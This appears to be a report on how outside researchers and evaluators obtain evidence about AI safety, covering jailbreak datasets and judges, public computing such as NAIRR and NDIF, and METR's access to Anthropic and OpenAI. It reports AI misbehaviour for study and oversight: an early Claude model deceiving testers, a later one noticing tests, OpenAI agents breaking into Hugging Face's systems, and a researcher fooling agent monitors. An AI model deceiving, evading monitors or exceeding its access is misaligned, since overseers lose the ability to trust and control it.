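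Staleness also makes progress hard to measure. Gray Swan's 2,679 saved attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. Google may have made the new model much safer, or the rate may have dropped because some of the saved attacks were developed against the older model and attackers had no chance to adapt to the new one. Only new attacks on Gemini 3 Pro could settle the question. Even on the same model, an attack that worked once often failed when Gray Swan repeated it, so a single try per attack gives a noisy result.

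Automatic judges are another source of error. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automatic judges score the same responses from two older Llama models. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand. On those responses, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, but 918 of these were clear failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human labeller counted as successful.

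The choice of judge could reverse a comparison. The human labels showed little difference between the models, with attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One automatic judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 2 look weaker. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama 3 look weaker, and this gap was statistically significant. The judges disagreed partly because they defined harm differently. One counted anything that was not a refusal, while others required the output to be dangerous. Some judges also made mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. The human labels came from one person and the models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the disagreement between judges.

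Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. When three reviewers reassessed 1,000 of Anthropic's attacks, Anthropic asked them whether the assistant had said "something bad" and left them to decide what that meant. Their agreement with one another and with the original attackers was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

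Competitors also learn what the judge will count as a success. In one scenario in the 2025 competition, participants had to make the agent write in French, which its rules forbade. One participant got credit by having it repeat a single French word that closely resembles an English one. Some of the 62,000 successes are therefore not real, and Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge when they chose attacks for the benchmark.

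Combining collections is hard because each team recorded different things. Anthropic counted conversations, the DEF CON organisers counted messages and Gray Swan counted attempts. A WildJailbreak entry contains an ideal response for training, while a JailbreakBench entry contains what the attacked model wrote. Anthropic's reviewers used 20 tags for types of harm, WildJailbreak has 13 risk categories and the 2025 competition had four. Anyone who merges these collections has to discard detail or judge every response again. Attacks on agents are especially hard to transfer, since an injection written for one calendar tool may not work on an agent that has a different one.

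A model can do very well on a public test without becoming much safer. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured this by training versions of a small Llama 2 model on different parts of WildJailbreak. One version was trained only on disguised harmful requests paired with refusals. The table compares it with a version that had no safety training and one trained on all four types of data in the collection.

| Training data | Successful attacks on WildJailbreak's own test | Successful attacks with jailbreaks from elsewhere | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
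|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Disguised harmful requests only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The version trained only on disguised attacks was fairly easy to break with jailbreaks that people outside the project had written, and it refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes, even though it looks like the safest of the three in the first column. The version trained on all four types did far better on both counts. Public attack data can therefore improve a model, but a test from the same source is not enough to judge the improvement.

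Gray Swan's private leaderboards reduce this problem, because most developers cannot train on attacks they haven't seen. However, companies that take part in the 2026 competition receive all the attacks on their own models, including those in the benchmark. A later version of a company's model could therefore score well because the company trained it on those attacks. A new round with new scenarios is a fairer test for these companies, and Dziemian and colleagues say they plan to write new scenarios for each round.

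## The US National AI Research Resource and other public research computing

Anyone can download a dataset such as WildJailbreak, but a researcher who wants to train or test models on it also needs powerful computers, which many universities cannot afford. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, along with data, models and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR helps outside researchers produce their own evidence about AI's risks, but it gives them little access to the evidence companies already hold.

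### What the partners provide

In 2020 Congress told NSF and the White House to form a task force to study whether a national resource was feasible, and the task force finished its work in 2023. According to NSF, it and 13 other federal agencies now take part in the pilot, along with 28 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. NSF brought together existing machines and donated services for the pilot instead of building a new national supercomputer. Researchers apply through one website.

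Much of the partners' support was computing. The Department of Energy provided time on its Summit supercomputer. Nvidia committed $30 million in support, including $24 million worth of computing, and Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits. Other partners offered datasets, software and training for students.

A few contributions directly concern AI safety. OpenAI committed up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety, evaluations and effects on society. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for testing safety and trust, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered tools for making AI systems more resistant to attack. Anthropic gave 10 researchers access to Claude, but for projects on climate change. NSF's list shows what each partner committed but not how much researchers have used.

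Model credits save researchers money, which is useful because a thorough test can require many thousands of paid queries. But they provide only the black-box access that any customer can buy.

The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a separate part called NAIRR Secure, which explores ways for researchers to work with sensitive, restricted-access data without exposing private information. Most contributions to it are medical, such as clinical records and a tool for linking them. A facility like this could in principle also hold an AI company's conversation logs, but no partner listed any among its contributions.

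### How a researcher applies

For the first call for projects, the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* asked US-based researchers and educators for a proposal of no more than three pages covering the scientific goal, the timetable, the computing and storage required, and the team's experience. Applicants named a preferred machine and an alternative. They also listed the citizenship of everyone who would need an account, because some of the machines are in federal facilities that restrict access.

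Staff from the participating sites reviewed each proposal for how well it fitted the call's theme, whether the team could start soon, whether the approach was feasible and whether the project needed advanced computing. Selected teams were supposed to finish within six months, send short updates after one month and three months, and write a three-page final report.

That first call focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It covered testing AI systems, explaining how they work, making them less vulnerable to attack and ensuring they meet safety guarantees. NAIRR would also consider projects in areas such as healthcare and the environment, but as a second priority.

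NAIRR required all results to be open and publishable. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum keep most of their findings private, so NAIRR adds research that anyone can check. But the rule suits some safety work badly. A team that found a working jailbreak for a popular product, or measured how much a model helps with a dangerous pathogen, would have good reason to withhold part of its results. Applicants could flag restrictions on what they planned to use, such as health records or export-controlled code, but the instructions made no exception for dangerous results.

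NSF has since added other ways to apply. A March 2026 copy of the portal's front page, in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, lists separate routes for research computing, start-up projects, classroom tools and "deep partnerships" with particular providers. In one such partnership, IBM and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, work with university teams. AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists a Boston University project on interpreting and improving models that handle more than text.

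### How much of the work concerns safety

NAIRR has grown quickly. NSF counted more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students by early 2026, and over 800 projects in September. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900, but this includes educators as well as research teams.

These totals don't show how many projects concern AI safety. NAIRR posts each project's title and abstract online, so somebody could count them, but the result would depend heavily on how safety is defined. The count could be limited to attempts to stop models from causing harm, or it could include any work on accuracy, bias or privacy, all of which the first call treated as part of trustworthy AI.

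Safety was the priority in the first round, but the projects also covered other subjects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions research on the safety of language models and on synthetic data for protecting privacy, as well as a model for aquatic sciences and a way to identify agricultural pests. The total of 800 projects is therefore not a measure of public support for safety research.

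One safety project using the resource, at the University of Washington, addresses backdoor attacks on large models. The portal featured it in March 2026. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in its input, while the model seems normal otherwise. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know which trigger to type.

A second project has already led to a paper, *NeuronGuard* (2026), which proposes spreading a model's safety signals more widely through its network. This is meant to help safety training hold up when someone disables particular parts of the model, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone can alter them. The researchers credit two NAIRR awards, which is good evidence that public computing reaches safety research. The credit does not show whether they could have done the work on other machines or whether any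 developer has adopted the method.

Counting awards can also overstate how many researchers benefit. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including NAIRR. Nine stated who could apply, but seven reported no measure of use or results. NAIRR did ask its first teams for final reports, so NSF may know more about outcomes than the award totals show.

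Lavinda, a chemist, also describes a case in which a company awarded a research team at a US university a workspace with 25 seats. The university required its IT department to review even free AI tools, so Lavinda asked for permission. Lavinda received an automated ticket but had no substantive reply 18 days later. This is a single case and did not involve NAIRR, but the company could count the workspace as awarded while the team was waiting to learn whether it could use it.

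### The Operations Center

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF's announcement did not give the cost, but Bruch, writing for the San Diego centre, reports that it received $35 million over five years. That is the maximum amount and duration of the single award that NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) had offered a year earlier.

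The award averages about $7 million a year, or roughly 1% of the more than $700 million that NSF invests in AI annually, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. It pays for staff and services. The center will run a single national portal, help and train users, connect datasets and software to the computing systems, and coordinate the organisations that provide them. It will also set up a forum where users can raise problems.

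NSF also barred the center from using the money to carry out its own research projects, buy or operate the machines on which researchers do their work, or run competitions to select and fund new resources. The center could therefore make NAIRR much easier to use, but it would not add computing power. The supply will still depend on other federal budgets and on company donations. If companies gave less, $7 million a year would replace little of what was lost, since Nvidia's commitment to the pilot alone was worth more than four times that amount.

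Helping researchers use public computing may matter as much as the amount supplied. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) examines whether national computing will reach researchers at institutions with less money, and whether those researchers know how to use it. A university with its own supercomputing staff can prepare a good application and adapt its software to an unfamiliar machine. A small college may have nobody who can do either, so training and support could help it more than additional computing hours.

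The center also has to define how NAIRR will measure its success. If it reports only the number of projects, outsiders will know little more than they do now. It could publish how many teams used their allocation, how many worked on safety, and what they found. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

NAIRR's long-term future is uncertain. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. MeriTalk reported in September that NAIRR still lacked permanent status, although a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill earlier in the year to establish it formally. Without such a law, a later administration could wind it down fairly easily. NSF has also cancelled many grants since April 2025, including some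 for work on detecting deepfakes. But the Trump administration has supported NAIRR, and its AI Action Plan recommended an operations center.

### Experiments on large open-weight models

Public computing is most useful for safety research when the model is already public. The best example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for studying the internal workings of large open-weight models. The NSF granted $9 million to launch it, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and gives researchers free remote access.

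The service addresses the problem that free models can still be very expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At a common level of precision, each weight takes up two bytes, so the model needs about 810 gigabytes of memory. A high-end processor that many laboratories use has 80 gigabytes, so a researcher would need at least 11 just to load the model, and would then have to split both the model and the experiment across them.

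These obstacles appear to have affected what researchers study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 184 papers on how AI models work internally. About 61% of those published since February 2023 examined only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open-weight models were available. Some researchers may have preferred small models because they are simpler to understand, but the cost and difficulty of using larger ones are probably part of the reason.

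NDIF keeps a model loaded on shared processors so that each researcher does not have to. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the method with an experiment on a smaller Llama model:

1. On an ordinary computer, the researcher writes a few lines of code using NNsight, NDIF's software. The code gives the model the words "The truth is the", sets three of its neurons (small units in its network) to a high value, and asks to save the output.
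2. NNsight does not run the experiment yet. It turns the code into a graph, which is a map of the planned operations and the points where they connect to the model. Some connections read a value from the model and others write a new value into it.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which passes it to the processors that already hold the model. If the model is very large, each processor holds one slice of it but receives the whole graph.
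4. The processors run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
5. NDIF collects the results, and the researcher's computer downloads only the values that the code asked to save.

The graph's one restriction is that it cannot use a value from late in the model's calculation to change an earlier step that produced that value, because the model calculates in order from input to output. Otherwise, researchers can do almost anything they could do with a copy of the model on their own machines, including changing its weights and training small additions to it.

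In the example, changing the three neurons makes the model complete the sentence with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth", so the researcher learns that these neurons help control the meaning of the answer. Watching the neurons without changing them could show only that they were active when the model gave a certain answer, which might be a coincidence. A black-box tester could neither watch the neurons nor change them.

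NDIF can also run several researchers' experiments on the same loaded copy of a model. On a conventional supercomputer, each team usually has to load and manage its own copy on its own share of the machine. Petals, an alternative system, spreads a model over many volunteers' computers and has to send large amounts of data between them and back to the user during an experiment, while NDIF sends only the instructions and the requested results.

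NDIF shows that researchers can do detailed experiments using the kind of interface for white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe. The developer of a closed model would probably need to restrict what users could save, since such a flexible interface might otherwise let someone copy the weights. But the main obstacle is getting developers' permission. NDIF can host only models whose developers have released the weights, so it cannot give researchers this access to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

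### What computing cannot replace

Researchers who wanted to get around this by training a leading model of their own would need far more computing than any public programme has offered them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group, identified none from universities.

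Open-weight models are therefore the usual substitute, and how good a substitute they are depends on the question.

| Question | What public computing allows | What a developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of a model control a certain behaviour? | A full experiment on an open-weight model | White-box access to check a closed model |
| Does a new kind of safety training work? | Training and attacking an open-weight model | A trial on a leading product |
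| Is an unreleased model dangerous? | Practice with the test on older models | Early access, perhaps with safeguards off |
| Do attackers reuse jailbreaks across companies? | Trying known jailbreaks on several models | Attack records from each company |
| How often does a chatbot mislead its users? | Simulated conversations | Logs of real conversations |

In the first two cases, researchers using public computing can produce strong evidence about open-weight models and reasonable guesses about closed ones. Those guesses are sometimes wrong. For example, a researcher who had tested only Qwen could not have predicted that the attacks that succeeded against it in Gray Swan's competition would all fail on Claude Opus 4.5.

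More computing hardly helps with the last two questions. A university team with unlimited computing could not repeat Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude's users, because simulated conversations would not show how often real people ask for relationship advice or what they say when they do. The companies' access programmes for researchers mostly offer credits and accounts, which do not supply this information either.

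### Schemes in Britain, Europe and California

Britain has instead bought its own machines. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with a £250 million investment in two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that scientists, public bodies and smaller companies can use them for free (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government has promised more than £1 billion to expand the resource to 20 times its 2025 size by 2030.

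The first results are encouraging. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. It found that 43 universities had used the machines for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users of a free service probably overstate its benefits somewhat, but the number of projects shows real demand.

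Owning the machines gives Britain more control over its supply than NSF has over donated computing, but the machines age quickly. In a year Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Capacity met demand during the period London Economics studied, but signs of strain were already appearing as the government gave start-ups more computing time.

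Demand may also grow faster than the planned expansion. Salmon reports a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, that Britain's annual need for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion processor-hours to 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is roughly a 30-fold increase, compared with the 20-fold expansion promised for AIRR. National programmes meet only about 15% of current demand, so most of the extra computing would have to come from elsewhere anyway. But they supply almost a third of what universities use, so a shortage would particularly hurt academics.

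By October 2025 the European Union's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19 sites for "AI Factories", which combine computing with technical support for start-ups, smaller companies and researchers.

California's plans are at a much earlier stage. SB 53, the 2025 state law better known for its rules on reporting AI incidents, provided for a group of experts to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law as passed gave the group until 1 January 2027 to report to the legislature and made its work depend on funding in the state budget.

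All these schemes serve AI research in general. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is much smaller but funds only alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The awards total £27 million, an average of £450,000 each, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026), which reported in March that a second round would probably open that summer.

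These grants can pay for researchers' time as well as computing. A standard NAIRR allocation provides only access to machines or services, so teams have to find money for salaries elsewhere. Small groups that want to work on safety may find salaries harder to fund than computing. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also gave support. Companies that help pay for outside research could influence which questions it addresses, although AISI says it relied on expert reviewers and a moderation board to select projects. Many of the projects are in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics, where researchers can make progress without a company's private data.

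## Access for independent evaluators and academic researchers

Researchers outside government depend on the companies for access to unreleased models and conversation logs. A specialist group can sign an agreement with a developer to examine its models or internal records. An academic can apply to a company's access scheme, which usually offers free credits for using its models. Anyone can also test the public product through an ordinary account without asking the company, but they risk breaking the terms of service.

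### Agreements, application schemes and uninvited testing

METR does most of its model testing under agreements with developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the involvement of their Chinese developers. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

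Apollo Research, a group founded in London, works on similar terms and looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety document published with the model in May 2025) disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so readily in tests. Anthropic changed the model before launch. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without much longer experiments.

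Application schemes reach more people but offer less. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gave successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits for models that any customer could use. The company chooses who receives them. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for a different technology by letting approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms and search engines. If a similar right covered chatbot logs, an outside team could attempt Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude's users without a co-author at Anthropic.

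| | Agreement with an evaluator | Application scheme | Uninvited testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The company | The company | Nobody |
| Usual access | Unreleased models, sometimes with internal data and staff | Free use of public models | Public models at the tester's expense |
| Company's control over publication | From redaction only to a full veto | Set by the scheme's terms | None in advance |
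| Main weakness | The tester needs the company's goodwill | Little more than a customer sees | Account bans and possible lawsuits |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone learns to control them. The speedup is almost impossible to assess from outside the company because much of the evidence concerns unreleased models and methods.

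METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list, which includes measures of each main stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

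METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were near 1.3 or 3.

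In one check, METR included models from all developers, and the estimate fell noticeably, to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR could not determine which explanation was correct.

METR was less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI, but guessed about 80%. On a simple reading, this means Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought other human factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

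Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to its opening statement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR shared its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table listing the subjects it could and could not discuss.

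According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. That is a good reason, because faster rivals would add to the risk METR was studying. But a company would also want to keep such details secret for commercial reasons. This case differs greatly from METR's spring exercise with four companies, in which METR reported that no redacted material had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

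Anthropic also narrowed the work while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed two further problems. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

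METR's figures cover well-specified, benchmark-style tasks, and METR was uncertain how far they applied to real-world work. Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. METR published no forecast for future models and no breakdown of the acceleration by stage of training. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. One reason to want this evidence published is that it might have led to more disagreement about the twofold estimate.

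METR disagreed with Anthropic on some points despite being given this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had been harsher in its May 2026 review of the previous risk report, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and to the weight the company put on the answers.

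### The case against black-box audits

METR could not have done this work by sending prompts to Claude. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued more generally that prompts and outputs are not enough for a serious audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so a tester who sees only outputs learns about a small sample of a model's behaviour and has little basis for predicting the rest. The tester also cannot examine the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked an answer that anyone who got past the filter would receive.

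A tester with white-box access can use the model's weights to calculate how a small change to the input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and so find attacks faster than by guessing. The tester can look for signs of a dangerous ability in the model's internal activity, or train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed absent returns. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the company's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look. They want every audit to state what access the auditor had, because a finding of no danger is much weaker evidence after a week of prompting than after a month with the weights.

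*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places a higher value on black-box access, calling it the necessary minimum for an informative audit. The paper points out that an auditor can easily question an AI system many times, and that the answers come from the system itself rather than a description of it. Such an audit also works the same way whatever the model's design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a necessary minimum need not be sufficient. Whether black-box access is enough depends on the claim an auditor wants to make. It is enough to find a jailbreak, and one successful jailbreak proves that a flaw exists, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs far stronger evidence.

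The main objection to deeper access is security. Every organisation that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target, and nobody can recall stolen model weights. METR's experience partly supports this concern. In an August 2026 update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key in March and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both cases as near misses and spent more on security.

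Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can work without taking the material away, either on the company's premises or through the kind of controlled interface that Charnock and colleagues favour, under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can also limit what their own staff know. METR's rules, as it described them in February 2026, sort information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures make a leak less likely but don't rule one out. Security is a strong reason not to send weights to a small non-profit, but a weak reason to stop its staff from reading documents on a company's own computers.

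### How access changed in 2025 and 2026

For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received some internal information and the model's chains of thought, but OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text before publication. By that October, Anthropic was sharing drafts of an entire risk assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR received both the redacted and unredacted versions, so it could compare the company's public account with its internal one.

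In early 2026 evaluators began testing the companies' defences as well as their models. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they reason in text that monitors can read.

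METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, repeated the exercise at OpenAI. The pair of testers found a number of new vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*, which dates the result to 22 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Most of the new access in these cases is outside-the-box, such as internal data, interviews and a look at security systems. There is less public evidence that evaluators can experiment freely on model weights, which Casper and colleagues also wanted. Few groups have benefited, and a university researcher applying for credits in 2026 was in much the same position as one applying in 2024.

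### Protection for uninvited testers

Terms of service usually forbid asking a model to help with a crime, so researchers who have no agreement with the developer risk breaking those terms when they test whether it will. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account, then banned another that Southen opened.

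*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their products in good faith. The legal promise is not to sue them if they follow rules such as reporting vulnerabilities responsibly and leaving other users' data alone. The technical promise is not to close their accounts. A company cannot easily tell a researcher's harmful prompts from a criminal's, so it could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance. It would also have to explain suspensions and let researchers appeal them.

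The researchers did not think company access schemes could replace these promises, because the company chooses who takes part and may favour people unlikely to embarrass it. But attackers can also claim to be doing research, so a company that tolerates suspicious accounts will sometimes tolerate theirs. Vouching for researchers in advance reduces this risk, but someone must again decide who takes part, and they could exclude an artist with no university affiliation. The legal promise is easier to defend, since a court can examine afterwards what someone did with a discovery.

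A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues returned to the subject with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which makes three linked proposals:

- Researchers would use a standard form that records the model version, the prompts, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it could harm.
- Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, under clear rules that protect the people who send them.
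- A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might affect.

The centre matters most when a flaw transfers between models, as many of the prompt injections in Gray Swan's competitions did. If a researcher reports such a flaw to only one company, the others remain exposed, but publishing it immediately also alerts attackers. The closest existing channel is the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which outside researchers cannot join.

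Companies have adopted parts of this. Several pay bounties for jailbreaks, but usually only for a narrow class. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions, and participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe-harbour statement for good-faith AI research that its clients can adopt. Companies that adopt it come close to making the legal promise Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wanted.

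American law has changed less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who grants exceptions to the ban on bypassing digital locks, declined to create one for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. That was probably right, and it means access depends largely on the companies' terms of service. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

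### The EU Code of Practice

Europe has done the most to turn these ideas into commitments. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must supplement its own tests by having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the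 risk is acceptable.

The obligation continues after release, when the company must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must also publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators. It may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who avoid disrupting the service, do not misuse personal data, create no serious danger to the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

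This covers both promises Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked for, and the limit on delay is much firmer than most terms evaluators have negotiated for themselves. Its weak point is selection, because the company still picks the evaluators and "adequate" is open to argument. The protection covers only people the company has accepted, so someone in Southen's position would gain little. The second exception could also become common, because few organisations have the staff to test for loss of control or biological risk.

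### The dismissals at OpenAI

None of these rules settles who inside a company may speak to an evaluator. That question became public in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The background to OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers was a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, in a statement published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered them by 2 October and cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI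 safety organisation.

OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled or who had received it.

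The researchers had set out their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that the reason given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no more detail. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also reports that the researchers considered working with outside groups part of their roles.

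Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still send it material the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who have annoyed it. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the policy, the messages or METR's account of them.

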